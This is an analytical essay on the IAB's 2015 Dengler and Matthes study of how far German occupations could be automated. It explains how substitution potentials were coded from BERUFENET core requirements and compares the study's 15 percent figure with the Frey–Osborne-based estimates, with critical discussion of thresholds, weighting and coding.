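# The IAB's 2015 study by Dengler and Matthes of how far occupations in Germany could be automated

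## The question the study set out to answer

In 2013 about 15 percent of employees in Germany worked in occupations in which computers or computer-controlled machines could already have done more than 70 percent of the tasks. The estimate comes from Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg, the research arm of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Matthes headed the institute's research group on occupational labour markets, where Dengler was a researcher. The estimate covers the roughly 29.4 million employees subject to social insurance contributions, which excludes civil servants and the self-employed.

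The IAB published the result in two texts in December 2015. The full account is a 32-page research report, IAB-Forschungsbericht 11/2015, by Dengler and Matthes (2015), *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt* ("Consequences of digitalisation for the world of work"). A shorter version for the general public, IAB-Kurzbericht 24/2015, is dated 14 December. The institute lists it in English as *Impacts of digitalisation for the working environment* (2015), with the subtitle "Hardly any occupation is completely substitutable". At the time, German newspapers and politicians were arguing about "Industrie 4.0", the networking of factories and machines, and whether it would put people out of work.

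### The American estimate and its German versions

Much of that argument went back to a US estimate. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations with a high probability of automation "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read the official descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each as automatable or not. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in it, given enough data. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from nine traits recorded in O*NET, the US Labor Department's occupational database, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the classifier to estimate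 the probability that each of the 702 occupations in the data was automatable, and called anything above 0.7 high risk and anything below 0.3 low risk.

So a probability of 0.8 means that an occupation resembles the ones the researchers had marked as fully automatable, not that 80 percent of its jobs will disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate.

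Two German teams applied these probabilities to Germany in April 2015. In *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, written for the Federal Ministry of Labour, Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) gave each German occupation the probabilities of its American counterparts. They found that 42 percent of German employees worked in occupations with a probability above 70 percent. For the United States they calculated 49 percent, slightly more than the original study, because they had to use different employment data.

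Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk, economists at the German bank ING-DiBa, estimated in *Die Roboter kommen* ("The robots are coming") that 59 percent of the jobs they examined, or 18.3 million of 30.9 million, were under threat in their present form. In a press release a few days later, the bank gave a time horizon of 10 to 20 years.

ING-DiBa's 59 percent and Bonin and colleagues' 42 percent are different quantities. The bank's tables weight the jobs in each occupation by their probability of automation, so every occupation adds something to the total.
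For example, 2.15 million office and secretarial workers at 89 percent come to 1.9 million threatened jobs, and 241,500 doctors and dentists at about 1 percent come to 3,100. Bonin and colleagues counted only people above a probability threshold, and counted each of them in full. The bank's total also includes people in marginal employment ("mini-jobs"), although Dengler and Matthes described the 59 percent as a share of employees subject to social insurance.

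Bonin and colleagues thought their own figure of 42 percent was unrealistic, because machines take over individual tasks, and people with the same job title do different tasks. They made a second estimate using PIAAC, an OECD survey that asks adults what they do at work. They used the American responses to estimate how the probability of automation varies with a person's tasks, then applied that relationship to the German respondents. The share of jobs with an automation probability above 70 percent fell to 12 percent in Germany and 9 percent in the United States.

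Their explanation was that many people in occupations thought likely to be automated also negotiate, advise and exchange information, which machines do badly. That is plausible, but the drop may also have a statistical cause. They reported that tasks and automation probabilities were not clearly related in the survey data. A model with weak predictors produces estimates closer to the average, so fewer of them exceed a high threshold.

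### Why routine tasks count as replaceable

Dengler and Matthes took their criterion from an older line of research. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed looking at work from a machine's point of view, as a series of tasks, and asking which of them a computer can perform. They called a task "routine" if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. The approach yields five types of task:

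- **Routine manual** tasks, such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line.
- **Routine cognitive** tasks, such as the calculations of a bookkeeper.
- **Nonroutine analytic** tasks, such as solving a new kind of problem.
- **Nonroutine interactive** tasks, such as persuading or managing people.
- **Nonroutine manual** tasks, such as driving a car through city traffic.

People do many nonroutine tasks without effort but cannot write down the rules they follow, so programmers cannot automate these tasks by coding the rules. A driver, for example, knows how to drive but cannot fully explain how.

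The economics fits into one line. Autor and colleagues wrote output as

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_N^{\beta}$$

where $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour, $C$ is computer capital and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers simply add together inside the bracket, so an employer can swap one for the other, and the price of computing sets the wage for routine work. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket, so cheaper computing makes it more productive. (The formula leaves out nonroutine manual work, which on their account computers neither replace nor help very much.) In US data from 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues found that routine work declined from the 1970s on, and that the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

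Frey and Osborne had dropped this criterion because, they argued, pattern recognition on large datasets lets computers do nonroutine work too, except where it depends on one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation in messy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Dengler and Matthes went back to programmable rules, a stricter test of what a machine can do.

A study's assessment of driving depends on whether it counts technology still in development. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace most workers in transport and logistics in the first wave, because computerised cars were in development. Dengler and Matthes treated driving as not yet replaceable, because self-driving vehicles ran only semi-autonomously, for testing and on certain routes.

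### The objections to borrowing American figures

Dengler and Matthes gave several reasons why American probabilities should not hold for Germany, and the reasons are of uneven quality.

Only the point about occupational structure is supported by data. The United States employs relatively more academics and managers, and Germany more clerical workers and craftspeople. Bonin and colleagues had charted the same contrast from OECD figures. They concluded that, on this ground, one would expect the German figure to be higher than the American one, because clerical and craft jobs have higher automation probabilities. Their direct transfer nevertheless produced a somewhat lower figure, so there are evidently important differences within the broad groups. The point also doesn't apply to the German transfer studies, which had already accounted for the different mix of occupations by applying the probabilities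 to German employment. It is an objection only to quoting the 47 percent as if it were a German number.

In Germany's dual system, apprentices learn in a firm and at a vocational school, and can go on to qualify as master craftsmen or technicians. Dengler and Matthes argued that this produces finer gradations of skill in the middle of the labour market, whereas most American high-school leavers work in jobs that need no formal vocational training. Their source for the claim about American school leavers dates from 1993. They offered no evidence on whether German training makes jobs easier or harder to automate.

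Dengler and Matthes also thought it extremely unlikely that people with the same job title do the same work in Germany and the United States. They argued by analogy that researchers had found it hard enough to establish which occupations are equivalent within Europe. Some direct evidence did exist by then. Bonin and colleagues had compared German and American tasks in the PIAAC survey and called the differences comparatively small. Americans more often taught, gave presentations, planned other people's activities and read manuals, all of which went with lower automation probabilities, so correcting for these differences would again raise the German figure. But PIAAC sorts people into fairly coarse occupational groups, so it cannot rule out large differences between, say, a German and an American electrician.

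Converting one country's occupational codes into another's also loses information, as the transfer studies themselves show. The American codes have no direct German equivalent, so both teams went through the international classification, ISCO. When several American codes matched one German occupation, ING-DiBa averaged their probabilities, and it dropped occupations that had no match. This left 369 German occupations covering 81 percent of the jobs. Bonin and colleagues instead spread the employees of each German occupation evenly over all its possible American matches, because using a single middle value makes very high and very low probabilities rarer. The even spread is also a guess, but it distorted the results less when they tried both methods on American data.

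The last criticism is that technology experts usually overestimate what technology will do. Dengler and Matthes gave no evidence of their own for this. Bonin and colleagues made the same criticism and cited the economist David Autor, who found that experts underrate the human advantage in flexibility, judgement and common sense. The criticism identifies a real weakness in Frey and Osborne's method. Their classifier reproduced their hand labels well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but that shows only that the labels were consistent. If the 70 labels overestimated what machines could do, the probabilities for the other 632 occupations were too high as well.

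These objections mean that nobody could tell how wrong a figure borrowed from the United States was. Bonin and colleagues conceded in a footnote that if task structures differ strongly between Germany and the United States, only a direct estimate for Germany avoids the problem. The objections don't show that the German share must be lower than 47 or 42 percent, and the available data point slightly towards a higher share.

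### A different question

Dengler and Matthes offered the first such estimate, and in making it they changed the question twice.

Dengler and Matthes asked which tasks within an occupation could be automated, whereas Frey and Osborne had asked about whole occupations. For each occupation, the two IAB researchers took the core requirements, the tasks and skills essential to practising it, from BERUFENET, the Federal Employment Agency's database of all occupations known in Germany. They then worked out what share of these a computer could handle. This share is the substitution potential (*Substituierbarkeitspotenzial*). Both studies use a 70 percent threshold, but they apply it to different measures. An occupation above the threshold in the American study is more than 70 percent likely to be fully automatable, whereas in the German study machines could do more than 70 percent of its core requirements,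 and people may still be indispensable for the rest.

However, the new measure is only partly based on tasks, because it assigns everyone in an occupation the same list of requirements, whatever they do at work. In a later IAB paper, *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Regional Labour Markets in Germany*, Kropp and Dengler (2019) acknowledged that this may overstate the share of automatable jobs. The 12 percent estimate is more detailed in this respect because it used individual workers' answers.

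Dengler and Matthes also shifted the question from the future to the present, arguing that one should find out what computers can already do before speculating about what they will be able to do. They fixed the date at 2013. The hand labels in Frey and Osborne's American study also referred to existing equipment, so the contrast is a little less sharp than it sounds. But the labellers assumed that somebody would gather all the necessary data, and they allowed for firms simplifying the work to suit the machine. Dengler and Matthes excluded anything that still faced technical obstacles to series use in Germany. They left out costs, law and ethics, so their result, like the American one, concerns technical feasibility only.

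| Estimate | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, US | Employees in occupations with an automation probability above 70 percent | 47 |
| ING-DiBa, Germany | Jobs weighted by the automation probability of the occupation | 59 |
| Bonin and colleagues, Germany, by occupation | Employees in occupations with an automation probability above 70 percent | 42 |
| Bonin and colleagues, Germany, by task | Jobs with an automation probability above 70 percent, given the worker's own tasks | 12 |
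| Dengler and Matthes, Germany | Employees in occupations with a substitution potential above 70 percent in 2013 | 15 |

The 12 and 15 percent figures are close, but neither confirms the other, because the first is about the next 10 to 20 years and the second is about 2013. Substitution potentials are shares of tasks, not probabilities, though the IAB has sometimes described them as probabilities. The 2015 short report contains the phrase "present automation probabilities", and Kropp and Dengler introduced "substitution potential" as another name for automation probability.

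### The four requirement levels

The other question was how the risk of automation varies with education. Frey and Osborne had found that it falls steeply as education rises, and Bonin and colleagues put the probability in Germany at 80 percent for people with only primary schooling and 18 percent for those with a doctorate. Many people in Germany have a vocational qualification but no degree, so the interesting cases there are between these two extremes.

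Dengler and Matthes used the German occupational classification of 2010, the KldB 2010, which sorts jobs by field of work and also by how complex they are. It has four requirement levels, each defined by the training that a job normally calls for:

- **Helper** (*Helfer*): no vocational training, or a one-year course.
- **Skilled worker** (*Fachkraft*): vocational training of at least two years, or an equivalent qualification from a vocational school.
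- **Specialist** (*Spezialist*): training as a master craftsman or technician, an advanced technical college qualification, or a bachelor's degree.
- **Expert** (*Experte*): a completed university course of at least four years.

The level is assigned to the job rather than the worker, so a graduate who stacks shelves counts as a helper. The IAB's English texts can use different labels for the levels. *The impacts of digitalisation on the working environment* (Dengler, 2016) uses "specialist" for jobs that require at least two years of training, which the list above calls skilled workers, and "complex specialist" for the next level up. The English abstract of the short report has the same usage, so "specialist activities" there means what skilled workers do, one level below technicians and master craftsmen.

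## How the substitution potential of an occupation is calculated

Dengler and Matthes used only a simple division to calculate an occupation's substitution potential in *In kaum einem Beruf ist der Mensch vollständig ersetzbar*, the German original of their short report. The quality of the result therefore depends on who wrote the lists of requirements and how the researchers decided what a machine could do.

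Dengler and Matthes had done most of this work a year earlier with Wiebke Paulus of the Federal Employment Agency's statistics department. *Berufliche Tasks auf dem deutschen Arbeitsmarkt* (Dengler, Matthes and Paulus 2014) sorts the requirements of German occupations into the five task types and documents the rules used.

### The requirements matrix

Careers advisers and job-placement staff use BERUFENET, and anyone can read it online for free. Its editors add an occupation if regulated training leads to it or if it matters on the labour market, for instance because collective wage agreements use the title. They have collected more than 300,000 job titles, including synonyms and male and female forms, and linked them to about 3,900 current occupations. An older title shares the profile of its successor, so a *Kraftfahrzeugmechaniker* (car mechanic) has the same requirements as a *Kraftfahrzeugmechatroniker*,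 the current name for the trade.

The website is built on a database, the requirements matrix, which lists the knowledge and skills each occupation normally requires. The matrix developed from a coding system that German labour offices used in the 1980s to match vacancies with applicants by computer. The agency now updates it from job advertisements, employers' searches and training courses, and checks about ten new requirements a month. Dengler and colleagues counted 3,935 occupations and 6,709 requirements in the 2013 matrix, but they also put the number of requirements at about 8,000 and did not explain the difference. The larger number may include soft skills, industries and places of work, which the agency catalogues but does not assign to particular occupations.

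Only core requirements enter the calculation. In an occupation that requires training, these are the skills that the training teaches; in other occupations, they are the skills that have proved essential in filling vacancies. A cook had 14 core requirements in 2014, including preparing soups, preparing roasts, costing, purchasing and checking deliveries. Food hygiene and developing recipes were "further requirements", which can be important but are not indispensable. Dengler and colleagues left further requirements out because they would make the picture of the occupation less clear. A skill's status can depend on the occupation, so knitting is a core requirement for a knitter but only a further requirement for someone who operates textile machines. The calculation excludes psychologists and all military occupations because they had no core requirements in the 2013 matrix.

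Occupational experts working for the agency, not the researchers, pick the core requirements, using training regulations and job advertisements. Dengler (2019) described this to a commission of the German parliament in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen und Veränderbarkeit von Berufsbildern*. This is an advantage because nobody wrote the lists with automation in mind.

However, the experts wrote the lists for careers advice and job placement, and Dengler and colleagues conceded that the lists follow no uniform scheme. They argued that the lists must be comprehensive because placement depends on them. That is a fair reply to the concern that tasks are missing, but it doesn't address how finely the lists divide the work. Nine of the cook's 14 core requirements are about making or garnishing different kinds of food, while costing is a single entry. The fine division is useful for placement,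 since an employer may well need someone who can make desserts. But if the list had combined soups and sauces into one entry, the cook's substitution potential could have changed even though the work was the same.

Lists like these can also be out of date. Dengler and colleagues accepted that expert databases usually reflect changes in work later than surveys do, but thought this did not matter for BERUFENET because it was constantly updated. The updating they described mostly adds new requirements. It is less clear how quickly old ones are removed, especially where a training regulation still contains them.

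### Deciding what a machine could do

Three coders independently assigned each requirement to a task type without looking at which occupations it belonged to. This should have kept their opinions about particular occupations out of the coding, but it also means that a requirement such as costing is assigned the same task type in every occupation, even though costing a menu and costing a bridge may not be equally easy to automate.

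The 2015 study counts the two routine task types as replaceable and the three nonroutine types as not replaceable. It is clear from the published figures that the study used this coding directly. Dengler and colleagues reported that the tasks in helper jobs in 2013 were 17.0 percent routine cognitive and 29.0 percent routine manual. These shares add up to 46.0 percent, the substitution potential that Dengler and Matthes later published for those jobs.

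For many requirements the coders could follow fixed rules about the words in them:

| Task type | Replaceable | Words that usually led to this type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | No | management, planning, design, programming | Planning the use of equipment |
| Nonroutine interactive | No | trade, advice, training, marketing | Telephone directory enquiries |
| Routine cognitive | Yes | administration, testing, surveying, diagnostics | Maintaining product data |
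| Routine manual | Yes | production, cultivation, harvesting, operating machines | Hot vulcanising |
| Nonroutine manual | No | renovation, dance, custom-made items, craft businesses | Bricklaying |

The coders departed from the rules only with good reason. They normally classified "management" as a nonroutine task, but classified *Postmanagement*, the handling of incoming and outgoing mail, as routine because computers could do it. If an entry combined two different tasks, such as tending and managing a mountain forest, they assigned it to two types. They left out entries that were not really skills, such as driving licences.

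Word rules make the coding consistent, but some of them separate words with very similar meanings. Entries with the word *Kontrolle* (checking) were assigned to a nonroutine type, while those with *Prüfung* (testing) or *Überwachung* (monitoring) were assigned to a routine one. Some entries may therefore have been coded differently because of their wording, even though the work was much the same.

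Accounts also differ on how much research went into each judgement. According to Dengler, the three coders researched whether a machine or algorithm could do each of the roughly 8,000 tasks, and Kropp and Dengler described the procedure the same way. According to the 2014 rules, the coders looked this up only when they were unsure whether a task was routine. The 2014 account is more detailed and dates from the time of the coding, so it is probably the better guide to the 2013 figures.

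Dengler and colleagues did not report how often the coders agreed. They argued that coding everything three times ensured high validity, because it identified the clear cases and because discussing the others made the rules more precise. But the discussions only show that these three people could agree. A reader would need at least the share of requirements on which the coders initially agreed, preferably corrected for chance, to judge whether three other people would have reached the same answers. The full list of codes was too long to print, but the researchers offered it on request.

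Dengler and Matthes checked whether the results looked sensible. As they expected, routine tasks made up less than 2 percent of doctors' work, and routine cognitive tasks made up about half of office clerks' work. This check would have exposed gross errors, but it is a weak test of the borderline cases.

### Borderline cases

Dengler and Matthes counted a task as replaceable if technology ready for series use in Germany could do it. Sorting products and calculating met this standard. Managing and advising did not, because computers could only support the people doing them.

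Driving on roads did not count as replaceable either. Dengler and Matthes pointed out that self-driving vehicles had undergone only limited testing and could not yet react properly to roadworks, accidents and other confusing situations. Care robots were already in use in Japan and the United States, but care of the elderly did not count as replaceable as long as technical problems stood in the way in Germany.

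Dengler and colleagues, by contrast, recoded driving an underground train as routine. They wrote that it had clearly been a nonroutine task in the past, but that computers had recently proved able to do it. They concluded that, in general, a task becomes "routine" as soon as a computer can do it. This keeps the coding up to date, but it makes the statement "machines can replace routine tasks" true by definition. In everyday language, a routine task is one that a person does out of habit, and it would be a real discovery that machines can do such tasks.

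All these decisions had to be yes or no. The IAB later described the test as whether a machine could do the task completely and automatically. This is easier to judge than what percentage of a task a machine could do, which would have required the coders to have far more information. The disadvantage is that a task counts as not automatable even if a machine could do nine tenths of it, which makes the substitution potential too low. But if machines can do most kinds of testing and not all, a "yes" for testing as a whole makes the potential too high, and nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

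### From judgements to a percentage

For an occupation $i$ with $K_i$ core requirements, of which $R_i$ are replaceable, the substitution potential is

$$S_i = \frac{R_i}{K_i} \times 100\%$$

An occupation with ten core requirements, seven of which a machine could do, would have a substitution potential of 70 percent. This is medium, because "high" means more than 70 percent. If the coders decided that a machine could do one more requirement, the potential would rise to 80 percent, which is high. A single judgement can therefore move an occupation, and everyone who works in it, into the top group. A cook has 14 requirements, so each judgement changes the potential by about 7 percentage points.

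The formula gives every core requirement the same weight, as if each took the same amount of time. If people in the invented occupation work 40 hours a week and spend two hours on each of the seven replaceable tasks, those tasks take 14 hours and the other three take 26. A machine could then do 70 percent of the core requirements but only 35 percent of the work, measured in hours. If the replaceable tasks took longer on average than the others, the formula would instead understate the share of hours a machine could replace.

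The institute explained in a later update of the study, IAB (2024), that it gives tasks equal weights because it has no information on how much time people in an occupation typically spend on each one. Other researchers in Germany had already noticed this gap. Alda, Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann (2013), in *BIBB Supplemental Task Survey to the Employment Survey 2012*, documented a survey that grew out of the question of how long employees spend on their tasks, and they thanked Matthes for her advice. A survey could hardly supply times for 3,900 occupations, since rare ones have too few respondents. But even rough times for the largest occupations would show whether equal weights raise or lower the 15 percent figure.

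### Averaging over occupations

To get a figure for a larger group $k$, such as all helper jobs, Dengler and Matthes averaged the occupations in it and weighted each by its number of employees in 2012:

$$S_k = \sum_{i \in k} \frac{N_i}{N_k}\, S_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of employees in occupation $i$ and $N_k$ the number in the whole group.

Suppose one invented occupation has a substitution potential of 80 percent and 10,000 employees, and another has 20 percent and 30,000 employees. The weighted average is

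$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 80\% + 30{,}000 \times 20\%}{40{,}000} = 35\%$$

A simple average would be 50 percent and would give the small occupation too much influence. Without weights, the result would also depend on how finely a classification divides the labour market. When Dengler and colleagues simply counted occupational groups, routine manual tasks were the main type in 32 percent of groups under the German classification of 1988 but in only 17 percent under that of 2010. The difference arose largely because the older classification divided technical and craft occupations into many more groups.

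The weights are partly guesswork, though, because employment statistics go down only to the five-digit groups of the KldB 2010, and a group can contain several BERUFENET occupations. Dengler and colleagues split the employees of each group evenly among its occupations and called this the best approximation available. If the two invented occupations belonged to the same group, the researchers would know only that the group had 40,000 employees. They would assign 20,000 to each occupation and arrive at 50 percent instead of the true 35.

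This probably affects the 15 percent figure too. When they counted employees, Dengler and Matthes referred to about 1,200 occupations rather than 3,900, which suggests that they averaged within the five-digit groups before sorting the groups into low, medium and high. In the example, all 40,000 people would then be in the medium category, although 10,000 of them work in an occupation with a substitution potential of 80 percent. In other groups, the averaging would put people in the high category even though their own occupation is below its threshold.

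### The lines at 30 and 70 percent

The last step sorts occupations by substitution potential into low (at most 30 percent), medium (up to 70 percent) and high (more than 70 percent). The cut-offs come from Frey and Osborne. Dengler and Matthes referred to them when describing an average of more than 70 percent in manufacturing occupations as a very high risk.

Using the same cut-offs as Frey and Osborne makes the two studies easy to compare. But Frey and Osborne applied theirs to probabilities, which does not explain why an occupation should count as highly replaceable when machines could do 71 percent of its core requirements but not when they could do 69 percent. The categories are a convenient summary of the distribution, and the 70 percent line has no special meaning for employment. An employer might be able to cut jobs in an occupation well below that line, or might need just as many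 people in one well above it if the remaining tasks have to be done on the spot.

### One profile for everyone, and technology alone

Dengler and colleagues acknowledged that a single profile per occupation cannot capture how much jobs with the same title differ, but they had reasons not to rely on surveys of workers. Some of the differences that surveys find may be errors, because coders can assign a worker's job title to the wrong occupation. And when Matthes and other colleagues developed a survey on tasks, they found that people are rather bad at judging whether a computer could do their work. These are good reasons for letting researchers judge what is replaceable, but they don't justify assuming that every bookkeeper does the same things. A study could combine workers' own lists of tasks with the researchers' coding.

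When Kropp and Dengler conceded this weakness, they cited Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, and Pfeiffer, and added that the measure neglects the ability of jobs to adapt. But they still expected occupations with high substitution potentials to change more than occupations with low ones. This much more modest claim uses the substitution potential only to rank occupations by how much they are likely to change, and a ranking can be useful even if the percentages are wrong. A correct ranking is not enough for the 15 percent figure, which depends on which occupations are above a fixed threshold.

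Dengler and Matthes deliberately left out cost, law and ethics. The coders could look up whether a machine can do a task, whereas costs depend on wages and on the individual firm. To those who object to the omission, the researchers reply that they never claimed to predict what employers will do. People will tend to keep a replaceable task if their work is cheaper, more flexible or better than the machine's, or if there are legal or ethical obstacles to automating it. The IAB later added that customers may value a product more because someone made it by hand. For these reasons, employers would have automated only some of the tasks that machines could do in 2013.

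## What the study found, overall and by skill level

In 2013, 4.4 million of the 29.4 million employees (15 percent) worked in occupations with a high substitution potential. Another 13.2 million (45 percent) worked in occupations with a medium potential, and 11.8 million (40 percent) in those with a low potential. A later IAB chart, *Betroffenheit der sozialversicherungspflichtig Beschäftigten vom Substituierbarkeitspotenzial der Berufe*, gives the same totals for 2013.

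Few people worked in occupations at either extreme. Of about 1,200 occupations, 170 had a substitution potential of zero, and 2.4 million people (8 percent) worked in them. Dengler and Matthes gave bus drivers, hairdressers, carers for the elderly, orchestral conductors and teachers as examples. Computers could still help in these jobs. Dengler and Matthes accepted that pupils could learn some of the content of lessons by e-learning, but teachers also teach social skills in the classroom and show pupils how to solve problems. The coders had to answer yes or no for each task, so partial help of this kind did not count.

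Machines could do every core requirement in 20 occupations, which employed 130,000 people, or 0.4 percent. They included proofreaders who check only spelling, grammar and typography, and mechanics who prepare, sieve and sort hard coal. The short report's subtitle, "Hardly any occupation is completely substitutable", is based on this finding. But the researchers probably averaged within groups of occupations, in which case a group reached 100 percent only if every occupation in it did. The averaging would then hide some fully replaceable occupations, and some with a potential of zero.

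Dengler and Matthes did not expect even the 20 occupations with 100 percent substitution potential to disappear. They thought coal and steel workers would spend more time controlling, monitoring, maintaining and repairing automated plant. They may well be right, but their own coding usually classified monitoring as routine. If monitoring became a core requirement of one of these occupations, its substitution potential would stay at 100 percent unless the other new tasks lowered it.

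### Production work and services

The potential varied widely between kinds of work. Among the IAB's 14 occupational segments, manufacturing occupations had the highest average, at more than 70 percent. Workers in this segment extract raw materials or make products from materials such as glass, plastic and paper. Technical manufacturing occupations, where people build vehicles, machines and industrial plant, averaged about 65 percent.

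In each of the other 12 segments the average was below 50 percent. It was lowest in social and cultural services, which include teaching and childcare. Dengler and Matthes also singled out cleaning and security work, which still consisted mainly of manual tasks that are hard to automate, despite robot vacuum cleaners and networked cameras.

In a short report on the federal states, the IAB put the share of employees in occupations with high automation potential at 8 percent in Berlin and more than 20 percent in Saarland. The share tended to be higher in states where manufacturing was more important to the economy.

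The word rules usually classified production and operating machines as routine, and training and advice as nonroutine, so factory occupations were bound to score well above teaching. These results are therefore not independent evidence that the coding was right. The averages are more informative about groups whose ranking is harder to guess from the rules, such as people with and without vocational training.

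### Why vocational training gave no protection on average

Dengler and Matthes found that the substitution potential falls at some, but not all, of the steps up the four requirement levels. One would expect it to fall at every step, since education usually brings higher earnings. The table gives their averages for Germany and the share of employees in Hamburg who work in high-potential occupations. The Hamburg figures come from an IAB presentation that used the 2013 potentials.

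| Requirement level | Average substitution potential, Germany (%) | Employees in high-potential occupations, Hamburg (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 46.0 | 7.2 |
| Skilled workers | 45.4 | 11.5 |
| Specialists | 33.4 | 12.2 |
| Experts | 18.8 | 0.6 |

Helpers and skilled workers had practically the same average automation potential. The gap of 0.6 percentage points is too small to interpret, because both averages depend on many borderline judgements. It was only from skilled workers to specialists, such as master craftsmen and technicians, and from specialists to experts that the potential clearly fell.

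Dengler and Matthes explained that helpers often do manual tasks that are hard to program. This fits the criterion of programmable rules, which doesn't depend on how much training a task requires. Clearing up a building site, for example, takes no apprenticeship but is hard to program because every site is different. A trained clerk's calculations are much easier to program, though they take longer to learn.

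In some occupations, Dengler and Matthes even found the tasks of skilled workers easier to automate than those of helpers. Paperwork could have this effect in nursing, for example. Dengler later described administrative tasks in nursing as replaceable, and nursing assistants probably do fewer of them than qualified nurses.

An occupation with a higher substitution potential can still leave more tasks for a person. In an invented example, a machine could do one of an assistant's seven core requirements and three of a nurse's ten. The potentials are 14 and 30 percent, but the nurse has seven tasks that need a person and the assistant has six. Training can add both replaceable and irreplaceable tasks, and the substitution potential measures only the replaceable share.

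The national averages also mix very different fields. If skilled workers had the higher potential in some occupations but not overall, helpers must have had the higher potential in others or worked more often in fields where potentials were high. So a school leaver cannot use the averages to judge whether an apprenticeship in a given trade leads to work that is harder to automate. The way the agency compiled its lists may also affect the comparison, because it took the core requirements of skilled occupations from training courses and those of helper occupations from experience in filling vacancies.

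The order is different in the Hamburg column. Specialists there were more likely than helpers to work in a high-potential occupation, although the national average for specialists was much lower than for helpers. Experts were lowest on both measures. The two measures can disagree because a group in which everyone has a potential of 50 percent has a high average but nobody above the 70 percent line. Hamburg is not typical of Germany, since only 9.3 percent of all its employees were above the line, and the national order may be different. Still, the averages do not show that the 4.4 million were mainly helpers.

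Dengler and Matthes concluded that further training was becoming more important for skilled workers as well as for people with few qualifications. The averages support including skilled workers, but they are little help in judging which training would work, because they describe jobs rather than what happens to people who take a course.

### How much depends on the 70 percent line

The short report also divides employees into 12 bands, which show how the 15 percent would change with a different cut-off. Dengler and Matthes published the employee numbers in the table below. The percentages are calculated from those numbers, and most do not appear in the short report.

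| Substitution potential of the occupation | Employees (millions) | Share of all employees (%) | Share in this band or a higher one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.43 | 8.3 | 100.0 |
| Over 0 to 10% | 2.10 | 7.1 | 91.7 |
| Over 10 to 20% | 2.83 | 9.6 | 84.6 |
| Over 20 to 30% | 4.43 | 15.1 | 75.0 |
| Over 30 to 40% | 3.05 | 10.4 | 59.9 |
| Over 40 to 50% | 2.77 | 9.4 | 49.5 |
| Over 50 to 60% | 4.86 | 16.5 | 40.1 |
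| Over 60 to 70% | 2.51 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| Over 70 to 80% | 2.63 | 8.9 | 15.0 |
| Over 80 to 90% | 1.02 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Over 90 to under 100% | 0.63 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For the same jobs and technology, the share of employees in high-potential occupations would have been 23.5 percent with the threshold at 60 percent and about 6 percent with it at 80 percent.

The result is sensitive to the coders' judgements. About 60 percent of the people in the high category were in the 70 to 80 percent band, just above the cutoff. If the coders had been slightly stricter, so that every potential came out 10 points lower (one core requirement in ten), the headline figure would have been 6 percent instead of 15. If they had been more generous by the same amount, it would have been 23.5 percent. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller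 than this, but the 15 percent figure could still be off by more than a point or two.

The bands also give a rough answer to a question that people often take the 15 percent to answer, namely how much of the work computers could do. If everyone in a band has the potential at its midpoint, the average for all employees is

$$\bar S \approx \frac{\sum_b N_b\, m_b}{\sum_b N_b} \approx 40\%$$

where $N_b$ is the number of employees in band $b$ and $m_b$ is the midpoint. The true average must lie between about 36 and 45 percent, the results if everyone were at the bottom or the top of their band. So in the average employee's occupation, computers could do roughly 40 percent of the core requirements. (This is not 40 percent of working hours, since the study gives every task the same weight.)

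The 15 percent is a share of employees, not of the work that computers could do. It includes every employee in an occupation with a potential of 75 percent, but none in an occupation with 65 percent. It therefore leaves out most replaceable tasks, because these belonged to people in occupations below the threshold. Most of the other 85 percent of employees were also affected, since nearly 92 percent of all employees worked in occupations where a machine could do at least one core requirement.

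The 15 percent figure measures only technical feasibility, so it is not a forecast of lost jobs. Dengler and Matthes thought that digitalisation might increase employment overall. People have to develop, build and maintain the machines and train others to use them, and higher productivity can lead to lower prices.

However, they also wrote that their results showed fears of massive job losses to be unfounded for the time being. That doesn't follow, because an occupation's substitution potential, whether high or low, doesn't show how many jobs will disappear. Suppose that ten clerks spend 40 percent of their time on tasks that a computer could do. If their firm automated those tasks and had no extra work for them, it would need only six clerks, although the occupation is far below the 70 percent line. The study contains no information on costs or demand, so it can't be used to estimate how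 often this would happen.

### The same data with a result of 47 percent

Three years later, in *The impacts of digital transformation on the labour market*, Dengler and Matthes (2018) used the 2013 data to argue that earlier studies had overestimated automation. They again found 15 percent of employees at risk when they assumed that only certain tasks were replaceable, but about 47 percent, similar to the earlier studies, when they assumed that entire occupations were. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) had already criticised Frey and Osborne's approach in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* for assuming that technology automates whole occupations rather than single tasks.

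Dengler and Matthes's summary of the article does not define when a whole occupation counts as replaceable, but the bands from 2015 narrow it down. The rule must have counted some occupations in full although machines could do only part of the work, because requiring machines to do all of it would give 0.4 percent. If the rule was a simple cut-off, it was between 40 and 50 percent of the work, since 49.5 percent of employees were in occupations where machines could do more than 40 percent and 40.1 percent were in occupations where they could do more than 50. A rule based on each occupation's main type of task could have produced a similar figure.

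Both calculations covered the same country and year and used the same judgements about technology, so the counting rule alone tripled the result. The gap between the German figure of 15 percent and the American figure of 47 percent is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the German researchers considered computers much less capable than the American study did.

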